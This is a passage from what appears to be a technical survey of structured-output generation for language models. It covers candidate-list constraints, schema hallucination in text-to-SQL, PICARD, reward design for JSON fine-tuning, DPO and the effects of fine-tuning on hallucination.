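The text outside α is fixed, so the model only chooses α. The next table shows how much the short list helps on average across the same six test sets. The LLaMA models were given four worked examples, while GENRE was fine-tuned. The whole catalogue contained 470,000 names for LLaMA and about six million for GENRE. LLaMA's scores are accuracy in percent, and GENRE's are F1.

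| Model | No constraint | Whole catalogue | Candidate list |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 37.4 | 54.5 | 77.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.3 | 50.6 | 77.5 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.1 | 68.2 | 80.3 |
| GENRE | 79.6 | 85.1 | 88.8 |

The smallest LLaMA model was 17 points behind the largest without a constraint, but three points behind with a candidate list. Some of this gain comes from the information in the list rather than from masking, because the list already excludes nearly all the wrong names. GENRE gained less because fine-tuning had already taught it how Wikipedia titles look.

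The extraction experiment used names from a catalogue of 2.7 million entities and 888 relations, and texts from the synthetic dataset introduced in *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*. The constraint raised LLaMA-33B's F1 from 17.5 to 36.0, slightly above the 34.8 that a GenIE model trained on other data scored. Precision, the share of extracted facts that were right, rose from 14.1% to 39.3%. About 61% of the constrained model's facts were still wrong, although every name in them was real.

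These percentages are out of date, since the LLaMA models date from early 2023, but the technique has become easier to use. By late 2024, all six engines in *JSONSchemaBench* supported fixed lists of values, so a developer can write the candidates for each document into an ordinary JSON schema. Engines have also become faster. The 2023 parser added 69 milliseconds per token for the extraction grammar, which had millions of rules, compared with the 54 milliseconds LLaMA-7B itself needed. The parser added only one millisecond for the short candidate lists.

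### Invented tables and columns

A database is a good case for this kind of constraint because its schema is a complete list of tables and columns. Researchers often use the term schema hallucination for an invented table or column. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, define it formally. Let refs(q) be all the pairs of a table t and a column c that a query q mentions. The query is free of schema hallucination if

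for every (t, c) in refs(q): t is a table of the database, and c is a column of t

The condition fails if the table is missing, if the column is missing, or if the column belongs to a different table. (Their wording also covers functions that the database does not support.)

Mishra and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini 500 questions about a standard test database of orders, customers and suppliers, and ran the queries it wrote on a live Oracle system. The table gives the number of queries in each of three conditions.

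| Condition | Failed to run | Ran, wrong result | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No schema in the prompt | 488 | 1 | 11 |
| Full schema in the prompt | 25 | 165 | 310 |
| Selected tables in the prompt, then a check of the names | 13 | 174 | 313 |

In the first condition, the model had to guess column names such as `O_ORDERDATE`. The researchers examined 50 of the failed queries. Of these, 41 used a table or column the model had invented, seven assigned a real column to the wrong table, and two used syntax from a different database system.

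Putting the schema in the prompt prevented nearly all of these failures without any constraint on decoding. Even if a constraint had then repaired all 25 remaining failures, and every repaired query had returned the right result, accuracy would have risen only from 62% to 67%. The other 165 errors came from queries that ran but returned the wrong result. The check in the third condition, which works on finished queries, barely changed the number of right answers. A later section covers this method.

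This database has only eight tables and 61 columns, and GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model. A company with thousands of columns may not be able to include them all in the prompt, and its results could then be closer to those in the first row. Constraints on names would be more useful for that company.

### How PICARD rejects a partial query

*PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) checks names as the model generates a query. At each step, it adds each of the model's few most probable tokens to the query so far and blocks any token that fails a check. The checks come in three levels, each stricter than the one before.

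PICARD's first level of checking splits the partial query into keywords, names and punctuation, and looks up the names in the database schema. One user asked for the email address, cell phone and home phone of each professional, and the model wrote `cell_phone`. The database has a `cell_number` column but no `cell_phone` column, so PICARD rejects the name as soon as it appears.

At the second level, the software also parses the query, so it can reject clauses in the wrong order and a reference such as `car_makers.model` if the table `car_makers` has no column called `model`.

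The third level deals with an awkward feature of SQL, which names the columns before the table. When asked for "the makers and models", the model wrote:

```
select maker, model from car_makers
```

Both column names exist somewhere in the database, so `select maker, model` is a valid start to a query. PICARD records that the query needs a table with these columns and checks this requirement after parsing the `from` clause. It then rejects `car_makers`, because only the table `model_list` contains both columns.

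A late rejection can leave a query with no good continuation, so PICARD works best with beam search, which keeps other partial queries to fall back on. The benefit grew most when the number of parallel queries went from one to two, and levelled off above four.

The researchers fine-tuned T5-3B on 7,000 pairs of questions and queries. Without PICARD, 12% of the model's queries caused an error. With PICARD, only 2% were unusable, all because the search ended without finding a valid query. When the model could also see values from the database, PICARD raised the share of queries that returned the right result from 74.4% to 79.3%. If PICARD left the other results unchanged, about half of the queries it repaired were right. That is a much higher share than in the diffusion-model test, where repairing over a quarter of the queries added only 0.3 points. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, because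 a model trained on the task is more likely to have the right name as its second choice.

### Real columns, wrong answers

Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested three frontier models on a retail database with 25 tables. Every prompt included the complete schema. In one condition, it also included a semantic layer, which describes what the data mean and how to use them. This one was a document of about 9,000 characters with conventions such as which sales table to use by default and how to calculate a profit margin. The table shows the share of 99 questions that the models answered correctly.

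| Model | Schema only | Schema and semantic layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

The differences between the models were not statistically significant in either condition, but the improvement from the document was significant for all three.

The inventory table records the stock of each product in each store every day, so a query for current stock should use only the latest day. The models often added up all the days instead, which gave totals about 1,000 times too high. Another error was treating promotion number 1 as a discount when it means "no discount". These queries used real tables and columns and ran normally, so PICARD's checks would have accepted them.

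Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, and the person who wrote the document already knew the dataset. A Claude model also judged the answers, though it judged both conditions. Rumiantsau and Fokeev did not count how many queries failed to run, so their study gives no rate of invented names for these models.

A semantic layer can also act as a constraint when the model chooses from a list of defined measures, such as "current stock", and a separate program writes the SQL. A request for an undefined measure then produces an error instead of a plausible number. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a 2026 test by dbt Labs, another vendor, in which GPT-5.3-Codex scored 84.1% when it wrote SQL itself and 100% through a semantic layer. The model can still choose the wrong measure, but it no longer has to work out the calculation.

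Another question is whether name errors appear only in complicated queries. In *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026) broke 500 questions into series of simpler ones, 1,384 in total, adding one condition at a time until each series reached the full question. Five older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini, wrote a query for each one, and a program classified the errors.

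The two most common kinds of error were contradictions of the schema, such as unknown columns, and extra clauses, such as an unnecessary sort or limit. A model that contradicted the schema in a simple query was fairly likely to do so again in the final one. Extra clauses were more likely than other errors to appear in the final query with no sign of them in the earlier steps.

When the models could see their earlier questions and queries, they repeated errors from earlier steps more often and made new errors less often. Average accuracy hardly changed (38.3% without this history and 37.6% with it).

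Checking names from the first step might therefore prevent some later errors, though Moore and colleagues did not test this. A name check cannot remove an extra clause, because the clause contains only legal keywords and real columns. The classification is also rough, because the program counts any clause absent from the reference query as an error, even a harmless one, and compares only the kind of error, not the particular name.

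### Types in program code

Programs also refer to things by name, and programming languages have rules about what each name can do. In TypeScript, if the variable `price` holds a number, `price.toFixed` is legal because numbers have a `toFixed` function, but `price.toUpperCase` is illegal because that function belongs to text. A grammar allows both, so a type constraint has to track every variable and its type to block names that do not fit.

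*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) presents such a constraint, first for a small theoretical language and then for TypeScript. The constraint uses what the paper calls prefix automata to check whether a partial program can still become a correctly typed one. Across several models, it more than halved compilation errors when the models wrote, translated or repaired code, and it consistently increased the share of programs that worked.

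The TypeScript filter that Biagiola and colleagues tested had a less favourable result, partly because it counted a function as an invented name if the model had not yet defined it. A database is easier to check because all its columns exist before the model starts. Types also do not show which external software packages exist, a problem that a later section covers.

### When the right name is missing

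A closed list forces a wrong answer if the right one is not on it. Suppose a text mentions a local band called DC, and the candidates are direct current, Washington, D.C. and DC Comics. The model may give a name outside the list a probability of 0.97, "DC Comics" 0.02 and "Washington, D.C." 0.01. Masking the outside name and rescaling the rest raises "DC Comics" to 0.67, and the output does not show that its original probability was only 0.02.

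The permitted names had a total probability of only 0.03 before rescaling, which is a warning sign available to the engine. A developer could record that total and send cases with a low total to a person. But the total can also be low because the model gave most of the probability to a different form of the right name, such as "D.C. Comics".

It is simpler to add a "none" option to the list:

```
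α → "Direct current" | "Washington, D.C." | "DC Comics" | "none"
```

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* includes a "no match" option in its grammars for linking entities and for working out what a pronoun refers to, but not in its grammar for disambiguation. De Cao and colleagues' definition of the task also allows for mentions with no entry in the knowledge base, but they followed earlier work and trained and tested only on mentions that have one. GENRE's score of 88.8 therefore does not reflect how often it would link an unknown person to a famous namesake.

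A model may ignore a "none" option, as several smaller models did in Usman's tests. The opposite error occurred in the 2023 extraction experiment, where the grammar allowed an empty list for texts that contain no facts. Beam search ranked the empty list first for every LLaMA model. An empty list needs only one token, the end marker, while a fact needs many, and each token lowers the total probability. For example, if a correct fact has 15 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, its total probability is 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.005. If the end marker has a probability of 0.01, the empty list ranks first, even though the model was 99% likely to write something else.

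The researchers solved this by adjusting the scores to favour longer outputs, but LLaMA-13B needed a strong adjustment. Without any adjustment, Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B trained to follow instructions, still ranked a non-empty list first only 46% of the time. A developer who adds a "none" option should therefore test it on documents that contain the answer as well as on documents that don't.

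### Rules that connect distant fields

Some rules relate two parts of an output, such as a rule that a contract record must give the same customer name at the beginning and the end. The grammars behind most engines cannot express this rule when names can be any length, because the engine's stack returns the most recent item first. That order works for closing nested brackets but not for repeating a name.

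If the possible names are known, a grammar can force a name to match in two places by including a separate version of the record for each name. This is practical for ten currencies but not for 2.7 million entities. The number of versions also multiplies when more than one kind of name must match. With ten currencies and 200 countries, the grammar would need 2,000 versions.

A specially written program can enforce rules that a grammar cannot, as PICARD does for columns and tables. But it often can't check a rule until the model has written both parts, such as the column and the table, and by then the output may be impossible to complete correctly. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this problem by generating several outputs in parallel, which takes more computation.

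Even a rule that is easy to enforce can introduce errors. Suppose an invoice lists items at 40, 50 and 30 dollars and a total of 120, and the model misreads the second price as 60. If the total comes last, a program can add up the items and force the model to write 130. The record is then consistent but has two wrong values. Without the constraint, the model might have copied the total correctly, and a simple check would then have found that it did not match the items.

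## What does fine-tuning fix, and what does it leave?

Fine-tuning makes malformed output much rarer, and with suitable training data it also makes the values more accurate. It cannot rule out malformed output or wrong values, because a fine-tuned model still gives every token some probability. The result depends heavily on the examples or rewards that developers choose. For example, one published reward function gives more than 80% of the maximum score to a record that has the right field names but no content.

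### Learning from correct records

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects pairs of an input x and a correct output y, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss:

L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

Fine-tuning weights every token equally, whether it is a bracket, a field name or a price. The model therefore learns all the task's conventions together, such as starting with a brace instead of a greeting, writing dates in the expected form and stopping at the end of the record.

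Perfecting the brackets, however, barely lowers the loss. Raising the probability of a correct bracket from 0.99 to 0.999 makes an error there ten times rarer but lowers the loss by only 0.009, compared with 0.033 for raising the probability of an uncertain word from 0.30 to 0.31.

Good training records are expensive to write by hand. *STAGE* (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026) made them from spreadsheet tables. A language model wrote a report around each table and proposed a JSON record, and a program discarded the example if any value in the record was missing from the source table. *STAGE* trained four small models on 18,560 examples and tested them on 851 others. The table gives percentages before and after training.

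| Model | Outputs that fit the schema | Values right | Records entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.2 → 98.2 | 68.8 → 90.7 | 38.0 → 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.6 → 96.4 | 45.9 → 85.0 | 21.5 → 60.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.7 → 95.0 | 36.1 → 82.7 | 11.3 → 59.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.6 → 93.4 | 19.5 → 80.7 | 4.1 → 53.5 |

After training, the smallest model was within five points of Qwen3-4B at following the schema but ten points behind on values. The test is fairly easy in one respect, because each report includes the original table. The same process also produced both the test reports and the training data, so the models may have learned some of its quirks.

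Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on three existing datasets instead lowered its schema compliance on this test by 6.8, 16.2 and 47.9 points, and its value accuracy by 9.2 to 34.5 points. The most harmful dataset consisted of function calls. This comparison can't isolate the effect of checking values against the source, because the datasets also differ in task and length. Records in one of them average 173 tokens, compared with 997 in STAGE.

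### Encodings that are easier to learn

The linearisation also affects how well a model learns. He and Choi (2023), in *Unleashing the True Potential of Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, fine-tuned BART-Large, a pre-trained model from 2019, on three encodings of the same information. For finding names in "Ann visited Singapore", the encodings would look roughly like this:

```
labels only        S-PERSON O S-LOCATION
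labels and words   <PERSON>Ann</PERSON> visited <LOCATION>Singapore</LOCATION>
English            "Ann" is a person; "Singapore" is a location
```

The next table shows the scores, out of 100. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on and labels the relation.

| Task | Labels only | Labels and words | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news | 70.3 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Names in mixed texts | 84.6 | 89.6 | 90.3 |
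| Dependency parsing, news | 90.5 | 93.2 | 94.3 |
| Constituency parsing, mixed texts | 93.4 | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| Parts of speech, news | 97.5 | 97.7 | 97.6 |

He and Choi suggest that the model that writes only labels learned the usual order of the name labels too rigidly. It may also lose its place in the sentence, but that cannot fully explain its errors on names, because labels alone worked well for parts of speech, where the model also writes one label per word.

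Familiar wording helped, as replacing phrases such as "a nominal subject" with abbreviations lowered dependency accuracy by 0.4 points on news and 1.6 on mixed texts. But longer output was not always better. Adding "isn't an entity" after every word outside a name lowered the score for names in news from 93.2 to 92.5.

All these scores come from constrained decoding, except those for the two label-based constituency encodings. Without it, the score for dependency parsing in English fell from 94.3 to 81.5, while the score for the version with labels and words hardly changed. The English version was the easiest to learn but also the most fragile, because it omits some of the parser's actions. A program has to infer them from the words, so one wrong word can make everything after it wrong.

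### Why a pass-or-fail reward teaches slowly

Reinforcement learning needs a scoring program instead of correct records. The model writes K outputs for the same input, the program gives each output i a reward rᵢ, and training uses the difference from the average of the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (K − 1)

Training makes outputs with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a valid record and 0 for an invalid one. If all K outputs get the same reward, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from that input. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is pᴷ + (1 − p)ᴷ. With eight outputs, it is 92% at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, so learning is slow when the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

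Partial credit gives failed outputs different scores. A simple version, in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), gives 1 for a record that fits the schema, 0.5 for valid JSON with missing fields or wrong types, and 0 for anything else. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, use a finer measure:

validator reward = correct tokens / all tokens

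If an output does not parse, Lu and colleagues' validator splits it at the error and also checks the remaining text. A second model, trained alongside the first, supplies another reward. They also teach the first model to write comments inside the JSON about its structure. The validator ignores these comments.

They used about 37,000 real schemas for training and 3,746 others for testing. The table shows the share of outputs that met all the requirements.

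| Model | Untrained | Supervised | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5% | 56.5% | 72.5% |

A smaller experiment tested the parts of the method separately. After 10,000 samples, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% with a pass-or-fail reward. Adding the finer validator, which gives partial credit, raised the score to 35.6%. Adding the comments instead, which give the model room to plan the record, raised it to 44.9%.

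Such comparisons need difficult schemas. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) reports that LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, follows the simple schemas of an older benchmark 88% to 96% of the time before reinforcement learning, and nearly always after it. But Lu and colleagues' main test doesn't measure faithfulness, because the model makes up a record that fits the schema, sometimes with a given string in one field, and has no document to misread.

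### Full marks for form, little for content

A reward can include content and still favour invention. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, score each record by comparing it with the correct one:

reward = ½ × (fields with the right value / all fields + smaller size / larger size)

Suppose the correct record has ten fields of similar size. A record with ten wrong values scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5. A record with four correct fields and nothing else scores ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. The model earns more by filling every field with errors than by giving only what it knows. (A separate reward of 0 or 1 checks that the reasoning and the answer are in the right tags.)

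Agarwal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with these rewards on 20,000 synthetic examples, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples with written reasoning. On 6,500 test items, the model got 62.4% of fields right on average, compared with 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.4% for DeepSeek-R1. They did not test the model before training, so the gain in validity or accuracy is unknown. They also did not count invented values.

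Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, add up five parts:

R = valid + keys + 0.5 × format + 0.5 × content + 0.1 × length

The first part is 1 if the output parses, and the second is 1 if it has all the required fields. The format part gives up to 0.8 for the code markers that chat models put around JSON. The content part measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1, and the length part deducts a little if the output is too long or too short. The maximum is 2.9, and a record with every field name but no content scores about 2.4.

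Hu and Wu's model still learned content, probably because training compares outputs for the same input. Once all of those outputs have the right form, they differ only in content. Validity rose during the first 100 training steps, and content improved mainly after that.

The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B on writing recipes as JSON. The content score combines word overlap with a rating by GPT-4.

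| Training | Parses | Structure right | Content score | Invented fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 72.1% | 65.4% | 80.0% | 14.1% |
| Full reward | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% | 1.5% |
| Reward without the keys part | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0% | – |

Without the keys part, the model learned to write valid JSON that left out required fields. The supervised baseline looks weak, since Qwen3-4B failed to write parseable JSON only 0.12% of the time in Ahn and colleagues' test, even without fine-tuning. Hu and Wu don't report how the model scores on recipes without fine-tuning.

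More recent reward designs make it harder for a model to score well on form alone. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) treats well-formedness and content accuracy as two factors of the reward, so a well-formed output scores low if its content is inaccurate. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026) gives zero reward to any output that is cut off or does not parse, and scores the rest mainly on how closely they match the correct document.

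Free text needs another kind of check. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that rewards for form cannot distinguish a field based on the input from generic filler. It uses a second language model to judge whether the text is based on the input, ignoring the formatting, so the reward is only as reliable as that model's judgments.

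### GrammarRL's two-way reward

GrammarRL trains a model under a mask, so every output is valid from the start and only the content has to improve. Tuccio and colleagues reward each output y for an input x with

r = (1 − λ) × direct / s₁ + λ × reverse / s₂

The direct part is the average log probability of the tokens in y given x, and the reverse part is the average log probability of the tokens in x given y. The original model computes both without the mask. The constants s₁ and s₂ put them on the same scale, and λ is normally 0.5.

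One task is to translate English into glosses, which are written labels for signs. In one example, the model before fine-tuning gives `THE` a probability of 0.82 and starts with it. No gloss consists of `THE` alone, so the mask forces the model to continue to `THEREFORE-DESC`. The fine-tuned model avoids this error.

Training used 2,000 to 4,000 inputs per task, without their correct answers. The table shows scores out of 100 before and after training, with a mask in both cases.

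| Llama model | Glosses | Classifying abstracts | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 34.2 → 57.0 | 38.4 → 39.4 | 43.5 → 57.8 |
| 3B | 62.8 → 68.6 | 44.2 → 49.2 | 68.1 → 81.2 |
| 8B | 61.1 → 75.4 | 47.8 → 56.0 | 75.2 → 78.7 |

Neither part of the reward works reliably alone. With only the direct part, the 1-billion-parameter model left 23.7% of the needed name fields empty, up from 8.6% before training. An empty field is always valid and often likely. With only the reverse part, the model left 2.1% empty, but its score for names was 54.8, below the 59.7 it reached with the direct part. Tuccio and colleagues suspect that it filled some fields that should have stayed empty or put the wrong words in others. A mixture of the two parts with λ = 0.25 scored 62.5.

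### Examples with nothing to extract

A model trained only on documents that contain every value learns that null never occurs. Many models already tend to fill every field. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) found that models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters had recall of 93% to 100% but precision of only 15% to 43%. They gave plausible values even when the document had none.

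The obvious remedy is to include training documents that lack some of the requested values, with null as the correct answer for those values. The supervised loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data, so it makes sense for values to be missing about as often in training as in real documents. None of the training studies described here varied how often values were missing.

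The closest evidence comes from function calling. Lu and colleagues used a benchmark in which only some requests match an available function. When none matches, the model should make no call.

| Model and training | Right when a function fits | Right when none fits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 36.6% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 97.6% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward | 85.4% | 65.7% |
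| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 39.0% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 97.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, reward | 95.1% | 45.0% |

Supervised training taught both models to make calls, including calls they should not have made. Before training, they made fewer of these unwanted calls partly because they could rarely write a usable call. Reward-based training largely fixed the unwanted calls in the larger model but not in the smaller one.

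A mask can create the same bias. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), restricting Qwen2.5-3B to a list of tool names lowered its reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the model then chose a tool even when none was suitable.

### Pairs of faithful and unfaithful outputs

Another approach shows the model two outputs for the same input, one faithful and one not. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss *Breaking the Chain* (2026) gives in full. With P for the model in training and P₀ for a frozen copy of the original, it is

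L = −log σ(β × [log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad))])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the faithful output gains probability relative to the unfaithful one.

Suppose two invoice records are identical up to the total, where one has 120 and the other 130. The probabilities of all the tokens before the total cancel out in the loss, so the training signal concentrates on the total and what follows, whereas in supervised training the total might be one token among a thousand. But this loss depends only on how likely one record is relative to the other, so it can fall even while both become less likely.

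The method needs a source of unfaithful outputs. *TrueBrief* (2026), which trains small models to summarise, generates them deliberately. Doing so makes it clear which output is worse, though the artificial errors may not resemble the model's own. *Combining Constrained and Unconstrained Decoding via Boosting* (2025) instead has GPT-4 choose the better of two sets of facts extracted from a Wikipedia text. The errors in these sets are real, but GPT-4 may choose the worse set.

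Training on pairs of outputs mainly teaches a model the difference between the outputs in each pair. Hu and Wu also trained Qwen3-4B on pairs of valid and invalid recipes. This raised the share of recipes with the right structure to 82.5%, 17 points higher than with supervised training, but raised the content score by only two points. Training for faithfulness does not guarantee the right format. In *Breaking the Chain*, results for Llama-3.1 8B varied between runs because the model sometimes wrote output that did not parse.

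### Training on facts the model does not know

Even correct training examples can increase hallucination. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using questions that Google's PaLM 2-S had to answer from memory. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in repeated attempts with ten different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

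The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on the other questions fell steadily, approximately following

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × known − 8.3 × unknown

Here "known" is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and "unknown" is the same for unknown examples. When half the training examples are known and half are unknown, a model that has learned only the known ones would score about 41%, and a model that has learned all of them would score about 36%. Stopping training early therefore avoids most of the harm. When all the examples were unknown, accuracy was 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data.

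Removing unknown facts from the training data also helped, but a very strict filter would remove too much. Training only on facts that the model always got right gave 40.5%, while training on facts it got right only some of the time gave 43.6%.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer models. Qwen 2.5-1.5B lost about 15 points on facts it had known, but none when it already knew all the training facts. The damage came mainly from learning facts about names that resemble existing ones. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made errors about real cities such as Milan. Learning facts about random codes did almost no harm, even with a million of them.

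Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about two points by penalizing the model when its predictions moved away from those of an earlier copy, and the model still learned the new facts. If the model only needs to learn a task, updating just the attention layers also works. Trained this way, it learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) instead adapts the training answers to what the base model already knows, and reports fewer hallucinations without a loss of general ability.

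These experiments concern recall, but an extraction model can read a company's name in the invoice and does not have to recall it. The risk arises when the target record contains something the document does not, such as "American" in the earlier record of a country music artist. Such an example teaches the model to add information. A check like the one in STAGE would remove the example, unless the same word appears elsewhere in the source. There is also a less direct risk, as *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

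### New schemas, other abilities and costs

Training on many schemas also helps models with new ones, but some models gain much less than others. Ahn and colleagues tested their models on a separate benchmark with more deeply nested records. On its strictest score, Qwen3-4B rose from 51.9% to 62.2%. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.2% to only 2.8%, although it had followed 93% of the schemas in the STAGE test.

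On real documents, training improved the validity of the output more than its content. It raised Qwen3-4B's schema compliance from 84.8% to 100% on invoices of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. In LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, training added 2.5 points for the shortest documents and 53.8 points for those of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. But the trained model was somewhat less accurate on individual invoice lines. Parsers have a related problem when they move from news to legal text.

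Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities. Lu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama on school mathematics and general knowledge, with all answers in JSON.

| Test | Untrained | Supervised | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 95.9% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| General knowledge | 71.8% | 67.0% | 70.7% |

Training by reward did less damage here, but it cost the 3-billion-parameter model more general knowledge (4.4 points) than supervised training did (0.9). Lu and colleagues report scores on a harder mathematics test of 85.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning and 41.4% for GPT-4o. That ranking is so unlikely that the result should not count as evidence either way.

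Fine-tuning small models takes a modest amount of computing. Hu and Wu needed about 11 hours on one consumer graphics card. Agarwal and colleagues used eight H100 data-centre processors for 20 hours, plus an older A100 for three hours. Preparing good examples can be more expensive than the computing, so rewards that don't need correct answers have an advantage.

Fine-tuning has to be repeated if the format changes. Hu and Wu warn that their model may not follow an entirely new schema without retraining, and GrammarRL needs a new training run for each grammar, which takes five to 18 hours on one H100. A constrained-decoding engine only has to compile the new schema.

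## How far can prompts, retrieval and checking get?

Prompts, retrieval and checks can make nearly all of a capable model's output valid without access to its weights or token probabilities. In a large test in August 2026, 96% of the outputs that first failed a schema check passed on a later attempt. Wrong values in valid output are much harder to catch. A recent detector from Google missed about a third of the wrong database queries in its tests.

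### What to put in the prompt

The first thing to include in the prompt is the schema, because without it the prompt doesn't specify the field names. In the email test by Tenckhoff and colleagues, about 10% of the records were fully correct when the models used a general JSON mode and had no information about the fields, compared with about 35% when the prompt contained the schema and an example record.

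Worked examples seem to help a model follow a format more than they help it copy the input accurately. In parsing tests by Bai and colleagues, five examples more than halved Qwen2.5-72B's unusable parses but did not reduce the share of trees with an altered word.

Field descriptions can state rules that a data type cannot express. Verma used them for rules such as "this count must equal the number of entities in the list". None of the 2,875 outputs checked against these rules broke one, though these outputs had already passed every simpler check. Four outputs broke a rule that did not appear anywhere in the prompt.

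Field order matters as well. Like a reasoning field, a field for a supporting quotation should come before the value that depends on it.

A prompt can also explain what the data mean. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite results from BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, where adding a sentence of background to each question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.9% to 54.9%. The same sentences raised human experts' accuracy from 72.4% to 93.0%, so people could not work out the missing information from the schema either.

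### Field names as instructions

Field names label values for the next program, but they also influence the model, which predicts each value from all the text before it. Le (2026) tested this in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, using seven models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each record had a reasoning field and an answer field, and Le changed only the name of the reasoning field, from `steps` to `Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps`.

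The schema appears twice in such a system, once in the prompt and once in the engine that enforces it. Le put the long name in the prompt, in the engine, or in both.

| Model | Short name in both | Long name in engine only | Long name in prompt only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 77.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4% | 69.8% | 77.0% | 76.7% |
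| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 15.4% | 13.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% |

With the long name in the engine only, five models improved and two got worse, but the engine forced them to write a field name that differed from the one in the prompt. The last column is closer to a normal system, where the names in the prompt and the engine match. In that column, six of the seven models scored 3 to 14 points higher than with the short name, and Qwen2.5-3B scored two points lower.

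The effects were weaker on a harder set of 500 problems, and most of them could be due to chance. One exception was the DeepSeek model, whose score fell from 41.8% to 24.0% when only the engine had the long name but rose to 47.4% when both copies had it. A developer can avoid such mismatches by generating both copies from the same file.

Le also derives a condition that guarantees a better field name will stay better under a mask. Masking can change expected accuracy by at most √(D/2), where D is the measure of distortion that Reddy and colleagues used. If D is 0.02 for both names, each accuracy can move by up to 10 percentage points, so the better name is sure to stay ahead only if it leads by more than 20 points without the mask. Most of the measured effects are smaller than that, so a developer has to test each name with the model that will use it.

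### Rewriting a prompt after seeing it fail

*When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, on the same school problems. An answer counted as usable only if it was right and the whole output was a valid JSON record with a reasoning field and an answer field. With no instructions about format, the models solved 77% to 85% of the problems, but none of the answers were usable, which is unsurprising because the prompt didn't mention JSON.

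The researchers then wrote a short prompt that asked for a JSON object with the two fields, and used their company's tool, AloLab, to improve the prompt. In each round, the target model answers a set of problems and a program scores the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looks for recurring failures and rewrites the prompt. After three rewrites, the tool keeps the version that scored best on a separate set of problems.

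| Model | Usable, short prompt | Usable, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 84.2% |
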